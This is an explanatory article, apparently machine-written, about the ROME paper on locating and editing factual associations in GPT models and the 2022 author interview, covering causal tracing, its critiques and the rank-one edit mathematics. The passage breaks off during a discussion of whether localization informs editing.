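# Kevin Meng and David Bau's 2022 interview with Yannic Kilcher on ROME, a method for locating and editing facts in language models

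## The video, its guests and the question of where a model keeps its facts

In early November 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine-learning research, published *ROME: Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT (Paper Explained & Author Interview)*. The video runs for 1 hour, 4 minutes and 58 seconds. Kilcher alternates between explaining the paper and interviewing two of the people who wrote it, Kevin Meng and David Bau.

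Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they pick up facts along the way. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", OpenAI's GPT-2 XL continues with "Seattle", although nobody entered that fact separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the place inside the model where this recall happens. They tested their answer by altering the model at that place so that it would put the Space Needle in Paris. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one of the model's many matrices.

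The video was out by 6 November 2022, the date on Lifeboat's *ROME*, a blog post that embeds it and reprints its description. The paper had been public since February. A follow-up on changing thousands of facts at once had appeared in October, and the authors were about to present ROME in New Orleans at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. No transcript or captions were available, so this account takes the order of the conversation from the published chapter list and its content from the paper, the project page and the authors' later teaching.

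The video has twelve chapters:

| Start | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 1:40 | Introduction |
| 1:40 | 5:15 | The main questions of the subfield |
| 6:55 | 11:45 | Causal tracing, the search for where facts sit |
| 18:40 | 5:50 | Experiments on the importance of MLP modules |
| 24:30 | 4:40 | How an MLP module stores information |
| 29:10 | 7:35 | Editing what a model knows |
| 36:45 | 2:15 | What it means to know something |
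| 39:00 | 6:40 | The experiments and CounterFact, the paper's test set of false statements |
| 45:40 | 5:35 | Obtaining the vectors that an edit needs |
| 51:15 | 6:45 | The best place in the model for an edit |
| 58:00 | 4:00 | What these models understand about language |
| 1:02:00 | 2:58 | Questions for other researchers |

The video's longest chapter by far is on causal tracing. The video mostly follows the paper's order, except that the paper explains how to compute the vectors for an edit before it reports any results, while the video returns to the vectors after the benchmark.

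### The people

Kilcher, the interviewer, has a doctorate from ETH Zurich's data analytics lab and is chief technology officer of DeepJudge, which builds software for processing legal documents, according to The Gradient's podcast episode *Yannic Kilcher on Being an AI Researcher and Educator*. His DeepJudge staff profile lists the subjects of his doctoral research as the robustness of neural networks, language processing, reinforcement learning and generative models.

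Meng was at MIT when the video came out. His homepage lists earlier publications on automated fact-checking, describing systems that pick out the claims in a text worth checking and compare them with outside evidence. He kept working on the paper's subject until at least May 2024, the date of his MIT thesis, *Interpreting and Editing Memory in Large Transformer Language Models* (Meng, 2024).

Bau joined Northeastern University as an assistant professor in 2022, after a doctorate at MIT and, before that, about two decades as a software engineer, mostly at Microsoft and Google. Bau's CV lists many papers on the internals of image-generating networks. ROME builds directly on one from 2020, which rewrites a rule inside an image generator by changing the network's weights, the numbers set by training. *Factual Association* (Kowshik and Feucht, 2024), notes for one of Bau's courses, mentions edits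 that produce horses wearing hats and trees growing out of church towers. ROME applies the same mathematics to language models. Since 2024 Bau has also directed the National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded service that lets researchers study the internals of models with up to a trillion parameters. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the two models in the ROME paper's main editing tests, have 1.5 billion and 6 billion.

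The paper has two more authors, Alex Andonian of MIT and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel. Belinkov co-wrote a 2020 study that traced gender bias in language models to particular internal components, and causal tracing adapts that study's technique.

### Why look for the place at all

The project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper by Meng, Bau and colleagues, gives two reasons for wanting to know where a model keeps a fact. The scientific reason is that the computations inside a large network are obscure even to the people who build it, and following a single fact through them is a manageable piece of the much larger problem of understanding them. The practical reason is that models get things wrong, reproduce biases and reveal private information, and their developers would like to repair a specific error without disturbing the rest of the model.

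Facts also go out of date. A language model's knowledge comes from its training data, and as Meng, Sharma and colleagues note in *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer*, the follow-up to ROME, the model has no built-in way to update it. Training a new model on newer text is expensive if the aim is to correct a single fact. Meng and colleagues mention that correcting the model directly could save energy. They also point out that the same procedure can be used to plant falsehoods.

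A repair only has to work, but an explanation has to be right about the mechanism. The paper leans towards explanation. Meng and colleagues describe ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge. They say it changes one fact at a time and isn't intended for large-scale use. They use the edit mainly as an experiment. If they have found where the model stores the Space Needle's location, writing a new city there should change the model's answers about the Space Needle however a user words the question, without changing its answers about other landmarks.

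### One prompt on its way through GPT

To run such experiments on many facts, the researchers write each fact in the same form, as a tuple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. The Space Needle example becomes (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). Another, from the project page, is (Megan Rapinoe, plays sport professionally, soccer). A template turns the subject and relation into a prompt that ends just before the object, and the model passes if it continues with the right object. This form suits encyclopedia facts but leaves out much else that a model may have learned. Meng and colleagues say that they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

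GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. It first cuts the prompt into tokens, the units of text it works with. Most common words are a single token, but "Needle" splits into "Need" and "le", so the six words of "The Space Needle is in downtown" make seven tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token (a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the token's first hidden state.

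Then come 48 layers. Each layer takes the hidden state of every token and adds two things to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from the layer's attention module, which computes it from the previous layer's hidden states for token $i$ and for all the tokens before it. Attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one token to another. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from the MLP module (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately:

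$$u = \gamma\!\left(h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}\right), \qquad k = \sigma(W_{fc}\,u), \qquad m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,k$$

The module rescales the token's current vector to a standard size ($\gamma$), which gives $u$. Each layer has its own matrix $W_{fc}$, which expands $u$ from 1,600 numbers to 6,400. A nonlinear function $\sigma$ then lets the large positive numbers through and pushes most of the negative ones towards zero, which gives $k$. The matrix $W_{proj}$ reduces $k$ to 1,600 numbers, which are added to the hidden state. ROME changes one of the model's 48 $W_{proj}$ matrices.

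Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so what an early layer contributes can remain available to all the later ones. The model computes a grid of 7 × 48 = 336 hidden states, but it makes its prediction from just one of them, the state of the last token, "downtown", after the last layer. A final step converts that vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and "Seattle" gets the highest probability.

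Attention in GPT runs only backwards, so a token's hidden states can't depend on later tokens. The hidden states at "le", where the subject's name ends, therefore depend only on "The Space Needle". They would be the same if the rest of the sentence were about the year the tower opened. Oexle (2023), in *AI research review*, a company blog post that credits Kilcher's video for its explanation, points out that any facts retrieved at this point must be about the Space Needle in general, because the text so far doesn't indicate that the network will have to name a location.

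But the model has to predict "Seattle" at "downtown", a token that by itself has no connection with the Space Needle. Attention must therefore carry something from the subject to the end of the prompt, and the architecture doesn't determine what. Perhaps attention carries only the identity of the building, and MLP modules working on "downtown" then supply the city. Or MLP modules working on "le" may have already supplied the city, along with much else about the tower, and attention fetches the result. Both routes end in "Seattle", so the output alone doesn't show which one the model used. Meng and colleagues favored the second because of their results from causal tracing, in which they corrupt the vectors for the subject and then restore single hidden states to see which ones bring "Seattle" back.

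### How researchers studied facts before

Earlier research, which Meng and colleagues summarize, mostly asked whether a model knows a fact and how many facts it knows. In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues proposed testing models with fill-in-the-blank sentences, and Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues later drew out more facts with more varied prompts. In 2020 Adam Roberts and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model, or trained it further, to answer factual questions without looking anything up. Both approaches test a model only through its answers. A correctly filled blank shows that the fact is available somewhere in the weights, but not which of the two routes above the model used. Fine-tuning adds a further complication because it changes the weights under study. In 2021 Zexuan Zhong and colleagues warned that prompts optimized on factual data can teach a model new facts while appearing to extract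 old ones. Even a correct answer is limited evidence of knowledge, since Yanai Elazar and colleagues found in the same year that models often answer differently when a question is reworded.

Some researchers had looked inside language models. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that MLP modules work like a memory, in which one matrix recognizes a pattern and the next returns the information associated with it. Damai Dai and colleagues tried to find the individual neurons that hold a given fact. They worked on BERT, a model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. GPT uses only the words to the left, so it was unclear how much of this work applied to GPT.

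The most common tool for looking inside a network was the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the city, off the network's hidden states. Bau still warns students that probes can mislead. In a class that Bau Lab (2026) recorded, he asked where in the network the knowledge of Miles Davis's instrument sits, and said that a probe will find it more or less everywhere. That result encourages people to picture the network as a "mysterious information gas", in which facts drift about until the word "trumpet" somehow comes out. A network with thousands of neurons nearly always contains the information a probe is trained to read. But a probe cannot show whether the network uses that information to produce its answer, because it only reads the states and does not change them.

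## How causal tracing finds the states that matter

Causal tracing changes the model's hidden states. Meng and colleagues corrupt the subject, then restore a single hidden state. If the right answer returns, that state contains information the model can use to produce the answer. The video's discussion of this method starts at 6:55.

### Three runs of one prompt

The method needs three kinds of run, all with the same model and the same prompt:

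1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual, and the researchers save all 336 hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the four subject tokens ("The", "Space", "Need" and "le") before the first layer. Attention then spreads the damage to "is", "in" and "downtown", and the model usually gives a wrong answer.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they overwrite the hidden state with the copy from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point without further interference.

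In GPT-2 XL, the noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, and Meng and colleagues repeat the process with ten noise samples per prompt. Much weaker noise hardly lowered the probability of the right answer, so restoring a state could raise it only slightly.

Two differences in probability summarize the result. Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the right object in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ its probability after the researchers restore the state of token $i$ at layer $l$. The total effect (TE) is what the noise takes away, and the indirect effect (IE) is what the restored state gives back:

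$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

In an example with invented numbers, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.70 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run, and 0.45 when the researchers restore the state of "le" at layer 15. The total effect is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, and the indirect effect of that state is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. Restoring one vector out of 336 therefore recovers about three-fifths of the lost probability.

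Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of indirect effects. These effects don't have to add up to the total effect. If the same information passes through ten states in a row, restoring any one of them may bring back the answer, and that recovery is then counted ten times.

### The early site and the late site

Meng and colleagues made such maps for 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Even for these statements, the correct object had an average probability of only 27.0% in the clean run. Noise reduced it to 8.47%, and the paper gives the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points.

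The states with large effects formed two groups. One was at the last token of the prompt, in the last layers. This late site was expected, because the model makes its prediction from the last token's final state. Restoring that state always brings back the full original probability, and the states just before it are almost as close to the output.

The early site was in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked at layer 15 (counting from 0), where restoring a single state raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the total effect. Nothing in the architecture requires one state to have such a large effect, since 32 layers remain, the model predicts the answer at a different token, and all the other states that the noise has reached are still corrupted.

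Both attention and MLP modules contribute to a hidden state, so its effect doesn't show which kind of module matters. The video turns to the MLP modules at 18:40. To tell the two apart, Meng and colleagues restored only the outputs of MLP modules or only those of attention modules. One output at a time had a negligible effect, which they took as a sign that the information builds up over several layers. They therefore restored the outputs of ten neighboring layers together:

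| Restored | At which token | Layer with the largest effect | Average indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last of the subject | Around 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last of the subject | Not given | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last of the prompt | Around 32 | About 8 |

MLP modules matter most at the early site and attention at the late one. Meng and colleagues therefore hypothesized that middle-layer MLP modules supply the facts at the subject's last token and that attention in higher layers retrieves them.

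They also checked whether the last token of the subject's name seemed important only because it was the last one they had corrupted. When they corrupted the following token as well, the effects shrank somewhat but stayed at the end of the name.

Some facts don't fit the pattern. The decisive token is "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric", because the first word is enough to identify the company. In one trace of a low-confidence prediction, no group of MLP outputs inside the subject's name was decisive. The prediction, "piano", seemed to come from the word "performing" elsewhere in the prompt.

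Causal tracing found the same two sites in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. In both models, however, attention in the first layers had a more visible effect at the end of the subject than it did in GPT-2 XL.

### Severing the MLP modules

A clean state restored at layer 5 of the token "le" passes through the MLP modules of all the later layers, so its effect may come from what it already contains or from what those modules add to it. To separate the two, Meng and colleagues restored a state as before but fixed the MLP outputs for that token to their values from the corrupted run. They describe this as severing the MLP modules from the path.

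With the MLP modules severed, clean states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while clean states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing the attention modules produced no such change. A clean state from a low layer therefore helps only if the middle MLP modules can process it, and by the higher layers that processing is done. This is consistent with MLP modules supplying the city while the model processes "le". The map of indirect effects shows that a clean state helps, but not which later modules its effect depends on.

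In the class of 10 February 2026 that Bau Lab recorded, Bau explained the experiment with an analogy about going to the gym. Suppose sending a car to take someone to the gym every morning makes them lose weight. To find out whether the exercise is responsible, you could send the car as usual but lock the gym's doors. If the person still loses weight, the cause may be that they no longer have time for a large breakfast.

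Bau said that he had nearly deleted the code for this experiment because he thought they would never be able to explain it in the paper. Other researchers now use the design and call it path patching. He thinks it may be overused, since its results can be noisy, and recommends it only with a good baseline. He also mentioned a test the group never ran, which would restore the MLP outputs at the early site while freezing attention in its corrupted state. If the right answer then failed to return, that would show that the two sites lie on one path. Without that test, the sites could in principle belong to two unrelated paths.

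### Miles Davis and Yo-Yo Ma

Bau now teaches causal tracing without noise. The model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" in one run and "Yo-Yo Ma plays the" with "cello" in the other. The experimenter copies a hidden state from the first run into the second and checks whether the model's answer for Yo-Yo Ma changes to "trumpet". Bau sometimes calls the two runs source and target because the Yo-Yo Ma sentence isn't corrupted.

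He ran it live on GPT-J, copying the state of "Davis" onto "Ma" at one layer after another. The answer remained "cello" at the last layer but switched to "trumpet" around layer 12 or 13. At the first layer, neither instrument got much probability, which Bau compared to asking the model about a "Yo-Yo Davis". He pointed out that this was a single example, but that with some 50,000 tokens to choose from, the model was unlikely to have produced "trumpet" by chance.

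Copying at the last layer fails because, according to Bau, attention has already moved the information to another token. The state of "Davis" may still contain information about the trumpet, but nothing the model does afterwards depends on it.

Bau gave a similar example with two athletes, Megan Rapinoe and Shaquille O'Neal. He had hoped that the state of the word "plays" would mean playing soccer in one sentence and playing basketball in the other. He is sure that the two vectors differ, and a probe could probably tell them apart. But copying "plays" from Rapinoe's sentence into O'Neal's didn't change the sport the model predicted, so the model wasn't using that difference, at least not from that state alone.

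Bau told the class that most people believe the MLP modules store the facts, but that this hypothesis is "not totally proven", even after the ROME paper.

### How the choice of corruption changes the result

Bau presents noise and swapping as two forms of the same experiment, but Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the two can give different results. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and restored MLP outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL. They found the clear peak near layer 16 that Meng and colleagues had reported when they used noise, but it hardly stood out when they swapped subjects. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps, depending on how many layers they restored together.

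Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that noise does more than remove information. Such vectors don't occur in training, so they may disturb the model's normal workings. Their evidence comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". A few attention heads (the separate units within an attention module) attend to the right name and copy it. On clean prompts, they gave that name 0.58 of their attention. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. With swapped names, they kept their usual pattern but attended to the other person's name. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swaps even gave the sharper peak.

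Meng and colleagues had tried other kinds of noise and found the same two sites, but every variant was still random noise, so those checks don't answer the objection. Bau's live demonstration helps a little, because a state swapped in at the end of the subject determined the answer. But the demonstration moved whole hidden states, while Zhang and Nanda's result concerns the MLP outputs.

Zhang and Nanda found two more choices that matter. One is the measure. Instead of the probability of the right answer, they recommend the logit difference: the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a wrong one, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". They added up the effects over all layers and divided the sum for the last subject token by the sum for the middle subject tokens:

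| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

A value above 1 means that the last token had more effect than the middle ones. Zhang and Nanda recommend using swaps with the logit difference, and with that combination the last token still has more effect, but only slightly more.

The other choice is to restore several layers together. With noise and windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one by one. Restoring a whole window may keep corrupted information out, or the layers may do something together that none can do alone. The second possibility fits Meng and colleagues' view that information accumulates across layers. Either way, the MLP peak is evidence about a range of layers, not the middle layer specifically.

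### Factual recall in newer models

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in all four models it tested. Unlike GPT-2, these models produce text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The study corrupted the subject with the same kind of noise, but two other methods, one that knocks out MLP modules and one based on gradients, also pointed to the early site.

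The sites can also depend on whether the prompt names an entity or shows a picture of it. According to *Too Late to Recall* (2025), language models show both sites when the prompt names the entity in words. Three LLaVA-type vision models, each built on such a language model, show only the late site when given a picture of the entity instead. Two other vision models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, show both.

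MLP modules may not always dominate the early site. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the restoration and severing experiments on 17 models. GPT models and most LLaMA models followed the original pattern. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models derived from Qwen, restoring early attention outputs at the last subject token also had a large effect.

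Severing gave a different result in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where severing the most important attention layers reduced the effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for MLP layers. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention, because information can take other routes around a blocked attention layer. They therefore set the outputs of each kind of module to zero, five layers at a time, and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions were still related to the subject. In the Qwen models, blocking early attention caused a large drop in that number.

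That result doesn't show that attention stores the facts, because recall would fail without attention even if every fact were in the MLP modules. The last token of a name would contain nothing about the tokens before it, so "le" would have no connection with the Space Needle.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers a model needs to recall a fact. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and swapped subjects instead of adding noise. They first froze the subject's hidden states at one layer and reused them in all later layers. On average, the states from about layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen were enough for the model to give the right answer. This agrees with Meng and colleagues' claim that recall at the subject ends well before the last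 layers.

Hochman and colleagues then removed as many of the earlier layers as they could without losing the answer. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. For about 80% of the facts, they also found a second set of layers that could produce the answer, usually deeper in the model. They call the common view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". But they can't tell whether a model uses the second set when it runs without intervention.

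Some facts also take more than one route to the end of the prompt. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) covers facts that depend on a date, such as who held an office in a given year. In the four models tested, one route runs through the last subject token, much as in the ROME paper. On the other, the date goes directly to the last token of the prompt, where MLP modules use it to favor the right answer. Both routes contribute on most prompts, and their contributions add up.

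## How the rank-one edit writes a new fact

Causal tracing changes hidden states, which the model computes afresh for every prompt. Any information the model keeps between prompts must be in its weights. Meng and Bau therefore needed a hypothesis about how the weights of an MLP module could store a fact (24:30 in the video) and a way to test it by changing those weights (29:10).

Meng and colleagues hypothesize that a middle-layer MLP module works as a lookup table. At the end of a subject's name, the module receives a vector that identifies the subject and outputs a vector containing what the model has memorized about that subject. Several middle layers do this in turn, and their outputs add up in the hidden state before attention carries the sum to the end of the prompt.

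The table is the matrix $W_{proj}$. Its input $k$ is the key that stands for the subject, and its output is the value, which for the Space Needle might include its city, height and opening year.

Meng and colleagues also conjecture that any middle MLP module could hold any fact equally well. They cite an earlier finding that reordering a transformer's layers changes its behavior very little. If the conjecture is right, rewriting one matrix should be enough to change a fact, even though tracing pointed to a range of layers.

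### Two sources for the idea of a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described an MLP module as thousands of small memories, one for each neuron. A neuron here is one of the numbers in the module's expanded middle vector. Its weights in the first matrix, $k_i$, detect a pattern in the text. Its weights in the second matrix, $v_i$, are what it adds to the output when it responds:

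$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 160 of its 65,536 neurons at random, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every sampled neuron. A neuron in layer 1 responded to fragments ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to text about TV shows.

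The output weights were harder to interpret. In the top layers, up to 3.5% of the time, the word a neuron's output favored most was the actual next word after the text fragment that most activated the neuron, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. In the first ten layers, the rate was close to zero. The experiment concerned next words in running text, so it is only indirect evidence for a store of facts about entities.

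The mathematics of ROME comes from Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*. They treated a layer of an image generator as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. In such a memory, the matrix as a whole stores many pairs of vectors, and multiplying it by a key returns the matching value: $Wk_i \approx v_i$. If all the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the matrix

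$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$$

returns every value exactly, because the product of any two different keys is zero. A matrix with 6,400 columns has room for only 6,400 such keys. It can store more if the keys overlap, at the price of some error in the values.

In the image generator, a key described one location in a picture and the value determined the shapes drawn there. A user could copy a rider's helmet, paste it onto one horse's head and mark a few other horses' heads to show how widely the change should apply. The program then rewrote the layer so that horses in new pictures wore hats. Because that layer included nonlinear steps, Bau and colleagues had to search for the new weights numerically. ROME can calculate its new weights exactly because $W_{proj}$ is a plain matrix.

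Geva and colleagues use "key" to mean each neuron's fixed set of weights, but in ROME a key is the pattern of activity across all 6,400 neurons, which changes with the subject.

Any matrix can serve as a memory of the second kind. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) builds on this observation to apply ROME to Mamba, a language model architecture that doesn't use attention. But the same algebra would also write a new pair into a matrix that had never stored a fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the old fact was.

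### Finding the key and the value

To change the Space Needle's location to Paris in the model, ROME needs a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and a value $v_*$ that makes the model output the new location. The explanation of how to obtain them is at 45:40 in the video.

For the key, Meng and colleagues run the model on text that ends with the subject's name and read $k$ at the last token. The result depends somewhat on the words before the name, so they average it over several contexts:

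$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject and each $x_j$ is a short random text that the model generates. The paper's main text describes 50 texts of 2 to 10 tokens, but its appendix describes 20, half of them five tokens long and half ten. The exact number seems to matter little, since adding more or longer texts made almost no difference, though using none lowered ROME's overall benchmark score from 89.2 to 86.1 out of 100.

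The value takes more work, because the model has never computed one for a Space Needle in Paris. Meng and colleagues replace the MLP module's output at the last subject token with a vector $z$, then adjust $z$ by gradient descent to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\big\|\,P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big)$$

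$P_z$ stands for the model's predictions with $z$ in place and $P$ for its normal predictions. The first term shrinks as the new object $o^*$, "Paris", becomes more likely after the prompt $p$. The second term uses the prompt $p'$, "Space Needle is a", and its KL divergence measures how far the predictions after $p'$ move from the original ones. This penalizes $z$ if the model no longer predicts that the Space Needle is a tower. Meng and colleagues call such damage "essence drift" and give the penalty a weight $\lambda$ of 100. The search takes at most 20 steps and doesn't change the model's weights. The final $z$ becomes $v_*$.

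The penalty covers only one kind of sentence, and drift still occurs. After an edit that credited Microsoft with the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". The formula also does not include the subject's other properties, such as the Space Needle's height.

Oexle compares the search to making an adversarial example, an input optimized to force a certain output from a network. The comparison points to a real weakness, which is that gradient descent accepts any vector that produces "Paris", whether or not it resembles the values the model learned for buildings that are in Paris. The search was designed to produce the new answer to the edited prompt, so that answer is no evidence for the storage hypothesis. Only prompts that the search didn't use can test the hypothesis.

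Researchers also know little about how a value encodes its facts, and Meng and colleagues call their own understanding of these vectors incomplete. Kowshik and Feucht describe later research from Bau's lab that tried to compute the answer from a subject's hidden state, using one linear formula per relation. This worked very well for some relations but less well for others, such as the one between a company and its CEO.

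### Writing the pair into the matrix

Let $W$ be the chosen layer's $W_{proj}$. Suppose that training has stored many pairs in it, with the keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$. Nobody has a list of these pairs, but Meng and colleagues assume that $W$ fits them with the smallest possible squared error. It then satisfies the standard equation for a least-squares fit:

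$$WKK^T = VK^T$$

The new matrix $W'$ should fit the old pairs as well as it can while returning exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$:

$$\text{minimize } \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } W'k_* = v_*$$

The usual method for minimizing under a constraint, Lagrange multipliers, adds one term to the earlier equation:

$$W'KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

$\Lambda$ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from this one removes $V$, and writing $C$ for $KK^T$ leaves

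$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

The condition $W'k_* = v_*$ then determines $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator is the difference between the value the matrix should return and the one it returns now. Since $V$ no longer appears in the formula, ROME doesn't need the old values. It needs only $C$, the covariance of the keys (without the usual subtraction of the mean), which describes the directions keys commonly point in. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 key vectors, collected at every token of a random sample of Wikipedia articles, not just at names. They computed it once and reused it for every edit.

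The added matrix is the product of one column vector and one row vector, which is what "rank one" means. In GPT-2 XL, it can change all 10.24 million numbers in $W_{proj}$, but the two vectors that determine it contain only 8,000 numbers in total. An edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor, including the search for $v_*$.

The model uses the edited matrix for every token of every later prompt, so the edit can affect other subjects too. For any key $k$, the output changes by

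$$W'k - Wk = \alpha\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The Space Needle's own key, $k_*$, has an $\alpha$ of 1 and gets the whole change. Every other key gets a share of that change, which depends on how much the key overlaps with $k_*$.

A case with only two dimensions makes this concrete. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, let $k_* = (1, 0)$, and let the desired value be $v_* = (0, 1)$. The matrix currently returns $(1, 0)$, so $\Lambda = (-1, 1)$ and

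$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Output before | Output after | Share of the change ($\alpha$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | 0.6 |

The key $(0, 1)$ is perpendicular to the edited key, so its output doesn't change. The key $(0.6, 0.8)$ overlaps with the edited key, so its output gets 60% of the change. If that key belonged to another landmark in Seattle, the edit would also have moved that landmark's output towards Paris.

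Setting $C$ to the identity in this example hides the effect of the covariance. Suppose that $k_* = (1, 1)$ and that the first number in a key is typically three times as large as the second, so $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If ROME ignored $C$, the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ would each get half of the change. With $C$, the first gets a tenth and the second gets nine-tenths. The edit mostly uses the direction in which other keys are small, so it changes their outputs less overall. Kowshik and Feucht describe $C^{-1}k_*$ as the "unskewed" direction of the key.

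### Directions or single neurons

ROME treats a memory as a direction in the space of keys. Individual neurons have no special role in the formula, and the edit would have the same effect if the keys were written in any other coordinates.

Damai Dai and colleagues' method for BERT instead selects up to about ten neurons that seem tied to a fact and changes their output weights. Meng and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the false object was more likely than the true one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before any edit and 100% with ROME. This result favors editing directions over editing individual neurons, although Meng and colleagues used the default settings of Dai's method, which was first developed for another kind of model.

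Geva and colleagues had also found that neurons work in combination. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the word that scored highest in the layer's combined output didn't score highest for any single neuron.

Single neurons may still be readable. The students who worked with Geva and colleagues found a pattern for every neuron they examined, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) rates such neurons almost as readable as the directions that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, extract from a model's activity.

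These findings could make ROME's keys easier to interpret. For example, the key for the Space Needle might be a readable combination of neurons for towers, tourist attractions and American cities. But the findings don't imply that any one neuron represents the Space Needle, so editing a single fact would still require the combination.

### Which layer to edit

The best place for an edit comes up at 51:15 in the video. Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. This layer is near the center of the range of layers where restoring MLP outputs had the largest effect. In the severing experiment, it is also roughly where a clean state stops depending on later MLP modules.

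Meng and colleagues also tried edits at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject. At that token, edits to the middle layers generalized best to reworded prompts and were best at leaving other subjects unchanged. Results on reworded prompts peaked at layer 18. These results matched those from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues took as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

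Oexle offers a possible reason why one matrix is enough. All the MLP modules add their outputs to the same hidden state, so any one of them may be able to override what the others have contributed.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether the match between tracing and editing results holds for individual facts. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, but tracing finds some facts in layers far from the average. If an edit works by overwriting a fact where it is stored, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact.

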